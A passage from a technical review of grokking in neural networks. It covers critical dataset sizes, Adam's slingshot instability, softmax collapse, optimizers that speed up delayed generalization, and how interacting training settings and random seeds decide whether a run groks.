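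Across ten moduli, the training-set size at which the measured times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the onset of grokking. But it was about 48% too high, and the offset changed with the training settings. The measured speed of memorization also depends on how training accuracy is scored. The researchers scored it with dropout on, and scoring it with dropout off made measured memorization two to fourteen times faster.

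A larger training set raises $f$ and slows memorization exponentially. The formulas therefore imply that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would consistently grok when trained on half of the table. The researchers found five exceptions between 173 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried produced a delay in all ten seeds. When they cut the training fraction for modulus 197, consistent grokking began at about 760,000 weights with 40% of the table and about 110,000 with 25%.

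These delays are much shorter than the well-known ones. Near the onset, many lasted only one to five passes, and a pass for modulus 113 takes 13 steps. The study explains when memorization starts to happen faster than generalization, but not why a network might then take another hundred thousand steps to generalize.

### Critical sizes in text

Zhu and colleagues looked for a critical training set size in language tasks, mainly judging whether film and business reviews are positive. Their one-layer transformers did not grok under ordinary conditions. To induce grokking, they multiplied the starting weights by 10, used a weak weight decay of 0.01 and removed dropout, following the recipe from Liu and colleagues' *Omnigrok*.

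On film reviews, the network fitted its training data while its accuracy on held-out reviews stayed at chance, then that accuracy jumped to about 87% after roughly 350,000 steps. With smaller shares of the data, it reached only about 67%. For the business reviews, the researchers also had to cut the training set to a tenth of its size, because with more data there was no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

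They define the critical size as the smallest dataset from which the network reaches its final held-out accuracy, whereas Varma and colleagues define it as the size at which memorizing and generalizing are equally efficient. By either definition, the threshold is not sharp for text. Training on a tenth of the business reviews instead of all of them lowered performance by only about 5%. On film reviews, adding data beyond the supposed critical size left the time to generalize at around 400,000 steps, whereas in modular addition it closed the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing.

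Zhu and colleagues also found that wider networks needed more film reviews to reach 80% accuracy, and concluded that the critical dataset size grows with the model. All of those networks had enlarged starting weights, so the trend may not hold for networks with standard ones. They conjecture that grokking is present but hidden in large language models, but their experiments show only that undoing several standard choices at once can delay generalization.

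### Multi-step reasoning

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that the makeup of the data matters more than its size. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. Atomic facts linked entities by relations, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Chaining two of them gave an inferred fact, in this case that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The training data included all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, and the transformer had to complete the rest without writing out the middle step.

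With 2,000 entities and 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic one, the network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on new inferred facts had not passed 9.2%. It needed about 50 times as many steps to reach near-perfect accuracy on them. At a batch size of 512, that is roughly 1,100 passes over the training data, compared with 23 to fit it.

Raising the ratio of inferred to atomic facts sped up generalization. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new inferred facts reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. When Wang and colleagues held the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing stayed about the same, measured in passes through the data. They concluded that whether a network groks depends on a critical data distribution, not a critical data size.

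In this experiment, however, the ratio is nearly the same as the training fraction. Every entity has 20 relations, and the researchers built inferred facts from 95% of the atomic ones, so there are about 19 possible inferred facts for each atomic fact. Ratios of 7.2, 9 and 18 therefore mean training on about 38%, 47% and 95% of the possible inferred facts. The delay disappears at 95%, which matches what happens in modular arithmetic. The experiment does rule out a fixed number of examples as the threshold.

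It also fits circuit efficiency better than the disagreement over terms suggests. If $A$ is the number of atomic facts and $\phi$ the ratio, a memorizing circuit stores about $(1+\phi)A$ facts. The generalizing circuit looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it stores at most two copies of the atomic facts, or $2A$. Memorizing therefore requires storing at least $(1+\phi)/2$ times as many facts, which is 4.1 times for a ratio of 7.2 and 9.5 times for a ratio of 18. Adding entities at a fixed ratio increases storage for both circuits by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change. In modular addition with a fixed modulus, the number of examples does matter, because more examples increase the storage needed for memorizing but not for the rule.

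*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the ratio to real-world facts. Most relations there have too few inferred facts, so the paper uses data augmentation to add more. It sets a minimum ratio for each relation separately, so a collection of facts can support reasoning about some relations and not others. The minimum is approximate and depends on the architecture.

A high overall ratio cannot make up for missing coverage. Wang and colleagues built a training set in which no inferred fact used a chosen 5% of the atomic facts. The network learned these atomic facts individually but still could not chain them after 2 million training steps. Its upper layers store only facts that served as the second step of an inference during training, and they cannot access facts stored in the lower layers.

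## The optimizer

The network in Power and colleagues' division run probably generalized without weight decay because its optimizer, Adam, can become unstable once the gradients are close to zero.

### How Adam handles tiny gradients

Adam's full update adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the divisor:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

The default value of $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. When a weight's gradient is much larger than that, $\epsilon$ has almost no effect, and a steady gradient gives steps of about $\eta$. When the gradient is much smaller, $\epsilon$ dominates the divisor and the steps shrink. A steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ moves the weight by $\eta/2$ per step, and one of $10^{-10}$ moves it by about $\eta/100$.

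In effect, Adam multiplies the gradient by $\eta/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, this multiplier can approach $10^5$ as the gradients vanish, whereas plain gradient descent always multiplies by the learning rate. A large multiplier is harmless while the gradients stay tiny. But $\hat v$ averages over many past steps, so when a gradient suddenly grows, the divisor increases only gradually.

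Suppose a weight's gradient jumps from almost zero to a value well above $\epsilon$. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two running averages, $\hat m$ rises to about a tenth of the new gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ to only about a thirtieth. The weight therefore moves by about $3.2\eta$, whether the new gradient is $10^{-4}$ or 1. So even small gradients from a few training examples can cause large updates to many weights at once.

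### The slingshot cycle

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, repeated the division experiment with a similar transformer, using Adam, no weight decay and the default $\epsilon$. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, and its held-out accuracy began to rise only after $10^5$ steps. Late in training it went through a repeating cycle, which they named the slingshot:

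1. Once the network has fitted its training data, the weights of its last layer grow quickly. Training loss is very low, and the features that feed into the last layer hardly change.
2. The growth stops abruptly. Training loss spikes, and the network gets some of its training examples wrong again.
3. The norm of the last layer levels off while the features change rapidly.
4. Training loss settles down again, and the last layer resumes its growth.

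Held-out accuracy tended to jump when growth ended and the plateau began. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in their own division runs. Held-out accuracy jumped with each loss spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps.

Thilak and colleagues then varied $\epsilon$. Smaller values produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. At $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the network had no slingshots and showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 steps. Other arithmetic tasks followed much the same pattern, although some runs had slingshots and still did not grok.

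Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, all of which divide by a running average of recent gradient size. They did not appear with gradient descent, with or without momentum, or with Adagrad. Adagrad divides by the accumulated size of all past gradients, so its divisor never shrinks, which probably explains why it produced no slingshots.

Thilak and colleagues also found slingshots outside arithmetic, in image classifiers and even in a six-layer linear network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, transformers usually reached their best held-out accuracy after the first slingshot, though with some settings they reached it before.

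### Whether grokking needs slingshots

In 2022, Thilak and colleagues wrote that grokking without explicit regularization happens "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots. *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, changed this to "predominantly" but still described grokking as absent without slingshots.

The experiments with $\epsilon$ are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because raising $\epsilon$ not only prevents slingshots but also shrinks the updates from small gradients. A steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ moves a weight by $\eta/2$ per step at the default $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, but by only $\eta/1000$ at $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. The network may then fail to generalize simply because it has almost stopped learning. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that too large an $\epsilon$ could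 end learning on grokking tasks where a smaller value would have let it continue.

Networks can also grok under optimizers that have no slingshots. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network on 49% of an addition table using plain full-batch gradient descent, squared error and no regularization. Held-out accuracy still rose late and steeply. Manir and Rupa's multilayer networks grokked under gradient descent with momentum, but with the help of weight decay.

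Gromov's network is simple enough that one can write down weights that solve the task. Each hidden unit squares its input. For the sum of $n$ and $m$ modulo $p$, let hidden unit $k$ compute

$$\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{p}+\varphi_k\right)+\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{p}+\psi_k\right)\right]^2,$$

where $\varphi_k$ and $\psi_k$ are random angles. Expanding the square gives several terms, one of which is $\cos(2\pi k(n+m)/p+\varphi_k+\psi_k)$. Now let the output weight from this unit to answer $q$ be $\cos(2\pi kq/p+\varphi_k+\psi_k)$. Multiplying the two produces the term

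$$\tfrac12\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(n+m-q)}{p}\right),$$

in which the random angles have canceled. If $q$ is the right answer, this term is $\tfrac12$ for every hidden unit, so the units add up. For any other $q$, the terms vary in sign and cancel. The remaining terms keep their random angles, so they also roughly cancel if the network is wide enough.

Gromov found that gradient descent and AdamW both reached weights close to this solution, with AdamW somewhat closer. Adaptive optimizers and regularization made the network grok sooner and with less data, and much of the improvement seemed to come from momentum. On this task, the optimizer affected the speed of learning far more than it affected which algorithm the network learned.

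Slingshots are therefore not necessary for grokking, as Thilak and colleagues' own experiments also suggest. With weight decay, their division network generalized about as well as without it, and much faster, with no clear slingshot. Training was also stable, and generalization similar, when they rescaled the last layer's weights and inputs to a fixed size.

They may still help when nothing else moves the network. In 100 runs of a small network learning the parity of 3 bits out of 40, the median change in the logarithm of held-out loss was −0.44 across a slingshot and −0.04 over an equally long stretch without one. Jumps of the same size in random directions, starting just before a slingshot, gave −0.37, and the difference from real slingshots was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit may therefore come from leaving the memorizing solution, with the direction mattering less.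 (These runs used AdamW with a little weight decay, so they say less about training without any.)

### Softmax collapse

Many networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay never generalize at all. Prieto and colleagues trace this to rounding in the calculation of the loss. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct answer's logit is $p_{\text{correct}}-1$. Training software usually does this calculation with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Adding anything much smaller than $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1.

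Once the correct logit is about 16 larger than every other, the other terms are too small to change the computed sum, since $e^{-16}\approx1.1\times10^{-7}$. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1, and the loss and the gradient for the correct answer are exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong answers still receive tiny gradients, but not enough for useful learning to continue. When Prieto and colleagues removed the correct-answer gradient from a network partway through generalizing, its progress stopped.

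*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this error, which it calls absorption, from underflow, in which a number is too small for the computer to represent at all. As the gap between logits grows, absorption occurs much earlier than underflow, which requires a gap of about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic.

To test whether collapse prevents grokking, Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and counted the collapsed examples. With enough training data, held-out accuracy rose until collapse set in. It stopped rising later when they calculated the softmax with 64-bit numbers, and earlier with 16-bit numbers. When they trained on only 40% of the addition table, collapse came before held-out accuracy improved, even with 64-bit numbers.

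The logits grow this large because scaling up the weights is an easy way to lower the loss. If an example has two possible answers and the correct logit is ahead by 5, the loss is about 0.0067. Doubling both logits widens the gap to 10 and cuts the loss to about 0.000045, although the network still gives the same answer. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than 1 scales up the logits on every example without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues call lowering the loss this way naïve loss minimization. After their networks had fitted the training data, the updates to the output layer pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 (1 means the same direction). Most of each update therefore made the network more confident without making it more accurate, until collapse ended learning.

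Weight decay opposes this growth directly, and squared error prevents it because the targets fix the size of the outputs. This helps explain why Gromov's network, like the two-layer networks of Kumar and colleagues, could grok without weight decay. The explanation is incomplete, because Prieto and colleagues trained deeper networks with squared error and no regularization, and those networks did not generalize.

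### Two ways to restore generalization

Prieto and colleagues tested their explanation with two changes to training. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(z)=\begin{cases}z+1 & \text{if } z\ge0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-z} & \text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

For logits of 20 and −20, the exponentials differ by a factor of about $10^{17}$, far beyond what 32-bit numbers can add accurately. With StableMax, the factor is 441. Networks trained with StableMax grokked without weight decay on arithmetic and parity tasks, including addition with 40% of the table, where using 64-bit numbers had not been enough to produce grokking. Their weight norm rose substantially as they grokked, further evidence that grokking does not require the norm to fall.

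The second change removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights $\theta$, and uses only the rest:

$$\nabla_\perp L=\nabla L-\frac{\theta\cdot\nabla L}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta.$$

The projected gradient stops the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights. With this method, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, with no long memorizing phase. On modular addition, the method was also faster than the best weight decay setting that Prieto and colleagues found.

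StableMax restores generalization but leaves the delay, while the projected gradient largely removes the delay. Rounding therefore explains why some networks never grok, and the pull toward larger weights explains much of why others grok late. This agrees with Truong's finding that, under cross-entropy, dividing a high-norm network's outputs undoes most of the added delay. However, the pull toward larger weights cannot fully explain delayed generalization, because ridge regression has a delay without any softmax.

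Neither change is a general improvement to training. In a standard image classifier on ImageNet, StableMax lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%, and the projected gradient made little difference. In a small language model trained for one pass over its text, the correct word was among the top five guesses 51.9% of the time with StableMax, down from 60.5% without it.

### What sets off a slingshot

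Softmax collapse seems to make slingshots harder to explain, since the weights of a network with almost no gradient should barely change. Prieto and colleagues suggested that slingshots might be a way out of collapse, but did not establish what causes them. Liu, Cao and colleagues argue that the rounding error that causes collapse also triggers slingshots.

In exact arithmetic, the gradients for one example's logits always add up to zero. The example pushes the correct logit up by exactly as much as it pushes all the others down, so the average of the last layer's weights across answers never moves. After collapse, the upward push is gone and only the small downward ones remain. The average $\bar W$ then drifts under gradient descent by

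$$\Delta\bar W=-\frac{\eta r}{K}\,\bar h$$

per step, where $r$ is the total probability on wrong answers, $K$ the number of possible answers and $\bar h$ the average of the features that feed into the last layer. The drift in the weights in turn pushes the features the opposite way. Each makes the other grow, and under the assumptions of the proof both grow exponentially.

This growth spreads out the features of similar examples, and some of those examples lose part of their lead. When the lead falls below the rounding threshold, the gradient for the correct answer reappears all at once. Liu, Cao and colleagues estimate the size of the resulting step. Before the spike, the average gradient is about $3\times10^{-9}$, and the returning gradient is at least $1.19\times10^{-7}$. With 0.9 and 0.95 for the running averages and a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the step is

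$$10^{-3}\times\frac{1.46\times10^{-8}}{2.7\times10^{-8}+10^{-8}}\approx4\times10^{-4}.$$

The measured updates were about that size at the spike, compared with about $10^{-5}$ just before it. The estimate is less accurate for the steps before the spike, where the formula gives updates of about $2\times10^{-4}$ for a steady gradient of $3\times10^{-9}$. Most weights presumably had gradients much smaller than the average. The formula also shows why a larger $\epsilon$ prevents slingshots. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the same returning gradient produces a step of about $1.5\times10^{-6}$, which is about 270 times smaller.

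Several interventions support this account. Calculating only the loss in 64-bit precision, with the weights still in 32-bit, removed the spikes. So did subtracting the mean from the logit gradients so that they summed to zero again. Preventing underflow while still allowing absorption did not remove the spikes. The researchers also switched from Adam to gradient descent once the loss had reached exactly zero, with the learning rate set to $10^5$ to imitate Adam's largest multiplier. A spike occurred at about the same epoch, but the network never recovered. Adam's adaptive divisor thus causes the oversized step and also lets the network recover afterward.

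Thilak and colleagues had suggested a different cause, related to the edge of stability. When gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves through a valley in the loss with curvature $c$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta c$. If $c$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. During training, the curvature often drifts toward this limit and stays near it while the loss oscillates. For a simplified adaptive optimizer, Thilak and colleagues derived a stricter limit of $2\epsilon/\eta$, or $2\times10^{-5}$ at the default settings. They also found that curvature peaked near the end of each growth phase.

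Both their hypothesis and the rounding account predict that raising $\epsilon$ removes slingshots, so that experiment cannot distinguish between them. Liu, Cao and colleagues proved that curvature tends to zero as a network becomes certain of its training answers under cross-entropy, but this does not rule out their hypothesis, because Adam's limit on curvature can also be tiny. The precision tests are more informative, because instability caused by curvature should not disappear when the loss is calculated more accurately. In one narrow network, 32-bit training produced spikes both early and late. With 64-bit numbers, the late spikes disappeared and the early oscillations remained, so a single run can contain both phenomena.

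If this is right, rounding stops a network trained without weight decay from learning, but under Adam it can later push the network out of that stuck state. This probably explains part of the timing of the best-known grokking curve, which comes from Power and colleagues' division run.

Ordinary training rarely produces visible slingshots. Weight decay limits the logits, and small batches make it unlikely that all the examples collapse together. In an image network trained with batches of 256, about half of the examples had collapsed after $10^6$ steps, but there was no spike. Individual examples often collapse even in language models. In a model with 110 million weights, Liu, Cao and colleagues found exactly zero loss on about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each step, mostly in predictable phrases. More precise arithmetic did not slow the growth of that model's logits,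 so the mechanism does not carry over unchanged. Loss spikes in large runs can also have other causes.

### Amplifying slow gradients

Other researchers have tried to shorten the delay by changing how the optimizer uses its gradients. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, start from the idea that memorization comes from the fast-changing part of the gradient and generalization from the slow part. Their method adds a multiple of the average recent gradient to the current one:

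$$\hat g_t=g_t+\lambda\,\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}g_{t-i}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the amplification and $w$ is the number of past steps in the average. The best values were $\lambda = 5$ and $w = 100$. With these values, a gradient component that stays the same for 100 steps is multiplied by six, while one that changes sign at every step is almost unaffected.

On multiplication modulo 97, a two-layer transformer reached 95% held-out accuracy in 39,890 steps with ordinary training. With Grokfast, which amplifies the slow part of the gradient, it took 2,940 steps, 13.6 times fewer. Starting the amplification only after the network had memorized its data reduced the count further, to 1,920 steps. Training on the slow part alone did not work, which is evidence against the fast and slow parts having cleanly separate roles.

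The headline 50-fold speed-up compares training that used both Grokfast and a weight decay of 0.01 with training that used neither. Ordinary training with the same decay was unstable, so decay alone doesn't explain the gain, but the comparison doesn't show how Grokfast would fare against well-chosen weight decay. Each step also took 2.4 times as long, which reduces the speed-up in actual time to about 20-fold. Storing 100 past gradients takes a lot of memory. A second version keeps a single running average instead, and it shortened the delay by a factor of 22 on MNIST with enlarged starting weights.

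### Learning how to change the gradient

In *NeuralGrok*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a second, smaller network to strengthen some parts of the main network's gradient. They set aside 2% of the training data and train the main network on the other 98%. The small network learns to adjust the gradients so that each update to the main network lowers the loss on the reserved examples. Neither network trains on the test set.

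They measured the number of steps to 95% held-out accuracy, training on half of the possible examples and using a weight decay of 0.001 throughout:

| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ modulo 97 | 1,650 | 1,780 | 900 |
| $a-b$ modulo 97 | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,467 |
| $a\times b$ modulo 97 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 918 |
| $a^2-b$ modulo 97 | 4,820 | 3,830 | 1,845 |
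| $ac+bd-e$ modulo 7 | Not within $10^6$ | 8,853 | 1,896 |

NeuralGrok was 1.4 to 3 times faster than ordinary training on the first four tasks. The original version of Grokfast was slightly slower than ordinary training on addition. On subtraction, the running-average version of Grokfast took 1,340 steps and was faster than NeuralGrok, but its accuracy was unstable afterward.

The strongest evidence for NeuralGrok comes from the hardest task, but the method succeeds there partly because it also rescales every gradient to the same overall size. When Zhou and colleagues added only this rescaling to ordinary training, the network learned the hardest task too, and its accuracy on addition became much steadier. This would be expected under an optimizer like Adam, because gradients of constant overall size cannot all shrink toward zero and then suddenly grow again.

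The baseline may also be weaker than it could be. Zhou and colleagues report that models trained the ordinary way could hardly generalize with a weight decay of 0.01, whereas many transformers in other studies grokked quickly with a decay of 1.

### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Like momentum, it keeps a running sum of gradients. This sum, like any matrix, can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ describe directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each. Muon replaces all those strengths with 1, so the update is approximately $UV^\top$. Directions in which the gradient is weak therefore get steps as large as those in which it is strong.

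*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025), the first test of Muon on grokking, compared it with AdamW on several arithmetic tasks and a parity task, using three versions of the softmax. On average, held-out accuracy first reached 95% at epoch 153 with AdamW and epoch 103 with Muon. The difference is statistically clear when all these conditions are pooled, but the pooled averages don't show how much it varies between tasks.

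Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested Muon's two changes separately. A one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97 needed 2,372 steps to generalize with AdamW and 1,856 with Muon. Evening out the size of the update across directions was enough to produce the gain, at 1,744 steps. Muon's other change, a scale factor that depends on the shape of the matrix, didn't help by itself. Muon's advantage depended on the learning rate and the task. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-3}$, AdamW was slightly faster, at 838 steps against 881. On subtraction, AdamW took 5,850 steps and Muon 8,925, and one of Muon's five runs failed to generalize. Wang attributes this to the scale factor, but Muon without it still took 6,230 steps, more than AdamW.

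All three methods have results for multiplication modulo 97, with 95% held-out accuracy as the threshold:

| Method | Comparison | Steps without | Steps with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokfast plus decay (Lee and colleagues) | No weight decay | 39,890 | about 790 | 50 |
| Grokfast (Zhou and colleagues) | Weight decay of 0.001 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1.1 |
| NeuralGrok (Zhou and colleagues) | Weight decay of 0.001 | 1,280 | 918 | 1.4 |
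| Muon (Wang) | AdamW | 2,250 | 1,850 | 1.2 |

The networks and other settings differ, so the rows don't rank the methods. But the number of steps varies by a factof only about two across the methods, while the baselines vary by a factor of 31, so Grokfast's large speed-up comes mostly from its slow baseline.

The measure of success can also change the result. Wang distinguishes the first step at which held-out accuracy reaches 95% from the step after which it stays there. A version of Muon that uses less computation and evens out the directions only roughly first reached 95% in 1,395 steps on average, compared with 1,750 for standard Muon. But in six of eight runs its accuracy later collapsed, sometimes to below 40%, and it took 3,800 steps to reach 95% and stay there. Standard Muon never dropped back below 95% in that comparison, and AdamW needed 4,932 steps by the stricter measure. In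 another set of runs at the same learning rate, standard Muon did drop back, and it took 4,744 steps by the stricter measure, against 6,044 for AdamW. Tveit and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used the first step at which a network reached 95%, so their speed-ups could shrink or grow under the stricter measure.

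## Interactions between settings, random seeds and rounding error

Most experiments on grokking change one setting and hold the rest fixed, but the effect of the change depends on the values of the other settings. Increasing weight decay can make a network grok when it would otherwise only memorize, or prevent a network that would otherwise grok from learning anything. Which of these happens depends partly on the learning rate and the amount of data, and also on chance when the settings are close to a border between two outcomes.

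### The phase diagram

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, mapped these outcomes in a phase diagram. Physicists use such maps to show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure. Here the axes are two training settings, each point is one run, and a run falls into one of four groups according to when it passes 90% accuracy:

| Outcome | Training accuracy passes 90% within $10^5$ steps | Held-out accuracy does too | Gap |
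|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt generalization ("comprehension") | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization only | Yes | No | – |
| Failure to learn ("confusion") | No | No | – |

Their simplest network learned to add whole numbers from 0 to 9, using 45 of the 55 possible pairs. It represented each number by a single adjustable value, added the two values, and passed the sum to a decoder, a small network that produced the answer. They held the learning rate of the representation at $10^{-3}$ and varied the learning rate and weight decay of the decoder. When the decoder had a high learning rate and little weight decay, it memorized the answers before the representation had put the numbers in order. Strong weight decay at a high learning rate kept it from fitting the training data. Grokking occurred in a band of settings between those that led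 to prompt generalization and those that led to memorization.

The effects of weight decay and batch size differ between networks. Weight decay on the decoder did not help the small addition network, but some decay considerably sped up generalization in a transformer learning addition modulo 53. At low decoder learning rates, the addition network grokked with small batches and generalized promptly with large ones, whereas Power and colleagues found that noise from small batches helped their transformer.

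Liu, Kitouni and colleagues conclude that grokking seems to be an undesirable phase caused by badly tuned settings. Their maps fit that conclusion, but the borders on the maps depend partly on the cutoffs in the table. Under those cutoffs, Power and colleagues' division run would count as memorization only.

### Crossing a border

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* includes a much larger map, with 7,560 runs of a two-layer network on addition modulo 23. The researchers used plain gradient descent for 24,000 steps at 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. For decays between $2\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$, the border between memorizing and generalizing runs lies near

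$$\eta\lambda\approx1.09\times10^{-4}.$$

Suppose someone raises the decay from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$. The fitted border implies three different results, depending on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | At the weaker decay | At the stronger decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Memorizes | Memorizes |
| 1 | Memorizes | Generalizes |
| 3 | Generalizes | Generalizes sooner |

An experimenter who tried only the lowest learning rate would conclude that weight decay has no effect on whether the network generalizes.

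The position of this border depends on how long the runs train. Since the time to generalize scales with $1/(\eta\lambda)$, a run twice as long would need only half the product $\eta\lambda$. More training does not help at the other end of the map, where decay is too strong. One run with a decay of about $1.25\times10^{-3}$ reached 94.8% training accuracy and then fell back to 20.4%. A similar sweep of 1,890 transformers produced the same broad layout. All the runs in each sweep shared one random seed and one choice of training examples, so the maps show the effect of the settings but not how far the borders would move with a different seed or different examples.

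Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied the training fraction and the width of the network as well. The sweep covered 384 combinations of settings, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with AdamW and a limit of 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 reached 95% held-out accuracy, at a time that roughly followed

$$T\propto H^{-0.27}D^{-2.04}\eta^{-0.50}\lambda^{-0.64},$$

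where $H$ is the width and $D$ the training fraction. Doubling the training fraction therefore cut the time about fourfold, while doubling the decay cut it by a factor of 1.6. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. Letting each pair of settings interact, and adding a term for the task, raised this to 82%.

The fitted interactions imply that stronger weight decay and a higher learning rate both save less time when there is more data. Kataria interprets the learning-rate interaction as the opposite, but its coefficient is positive, which in a formula for time means a smaller saving. Kataria also conjectures that memorization is stable when weight decay is below about 1. The sweep doesn't support this, because some runs generalized at a weight decay of 0.1, and those that didn't had only 150,000 steps to do so.

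### Changing only which examples are in the training set

The choice of training examples can also determine whether a run groks, even when their number stays the same. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer without weight decay on a random half of the addition table modulo 97, and it grokked. They then split the table so that $a+b$ and $b+a$ were either both in the training data or both held out. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, held-out accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 steps.

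A mirrored sum adds little information, since the order of the two numbers doesn't change the answer. Tian and colleagues therefore measure coverage, the share of sums that appear in the training data in at least one order. A random half of the table covers about 75% of them, while the mirrored split covers only 50%, roughly as much as a random 30% of the table would. The coverage needed for grokking was nearly the same in both kinds of split. With random splits, the network failed at 64% and grokked at 70%. With splits that kept only some of the mirrored sums together, it failed at 65% and grokked at 68%.

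They also remade the map of learning rate and weight decay at increasing dataset sizes. The task was $x^y$ modulo 1997, with both inputs below a limit that they raised from 97 to 1997. As the dataset grew, memorization gradually disappeared from the map and prompt generalization appeared, but no run grokked at any size. When they lowered the modulus to 997, grokking appeared at limits of 197, 397 and 597, but not at 97 or 797.

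Like Kumar and colleagues, they hold that grokking requires an intermediate amount of data, enough to determine the rule but little enough that the model can fit it without learning the rule. They add that on some tasks no amount of data meets both conditions, so changing the learning rate and weight decay can produce the other outcomes but not grokking. They tested a finite grid of settings with one seed per map, so it is safer to say that grokking became hard to find than that it cannot occur.

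### Comparisons that changed several settings

If the effect of each setting depends on the others, a comparison between two architectures or two activation functions can easily measure something else. Manir and Rupa set out to remove such confounds, and their results show how hard that is. They compared three activation functions in four-layer networks learning addition modulo 97, with five runs each in two configurations:

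| Activation | First configuration: runs that generalized | Mean delay | Second configuration: runs that generalized | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 266,000 | 5 of 5 | 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 | 242,667 | 2 of 5 | 188,000 |

GELU came last in the first configuration and was clearly best in the second. Manir and Rupa argue that weight decay, which was four times stronger in the first configuration, kept the GELU network from memorizing there. That is plausible, because a wider GELU network in their decay sweep also failed to memorize at this strength. But the configurations also differed in learning rate (0.01 and 0.03) and width (256 and 512), so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three settings. The ranking in the first configuration is also uncertain, because a split as uneven as 0 of 5 against 3 of 5 would occur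 about one time in six even if GELU and tanh were equally likely to succeed.

Their result on depth has the same problem. Two-layer networks generalized in four of five runs, four-layer networks in none, and eight-layer networks in three. The eight-layer networks were twice as wide and had layer normalization and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need stabilizing features like these to grok. But in the activation experiment, a plain four-layer GELU network generalized in all five runs of the second configuration, so the four-layer networks in the depth experiment probably failed because of their settings.

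At first, the transformer seemed to take 2.18 times as long to generalize as the multilayer network. After Manir and Rupa corrected inconsistent settings, the ratio fell to 1.11, with mean delays of 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the multilayer network. When they then gave each network the weight decay that had worked best in its own sweep, the ratio rose to 1.90.

They explain the last change by saying the transformer's earlier weight decay was a poor choice. But in the weight-decay results, the transformer's mean delay was the same at both decays. The ratio rose because doubling the multilayer network's decay cut its delay to 26,800 steps. Even the ratio of 1.90 is uncertain, since the transformer's delays varied so much that the 24,000-step difference between the networks' mean delays has a standard error of about 17,600 steps. On multiplication, the ratio was 1.42. The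 two networks also used different optimizers throughout, so none of these ratios isolates the effect of architecture.

### Success as a rate

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measures the share of training runs in which grokking occurs. The model is a transformer with 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. Its developers had pretrained it on 500,000 tokens of web text, which left it performing at chance on standard benchmarks. Ootani trained it further on single-digit arithmetic and counted a run as a success if its best held-out accuracy reached 70%.

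For addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 possible sums in the training set, the success rate depended strongly on weight decay:

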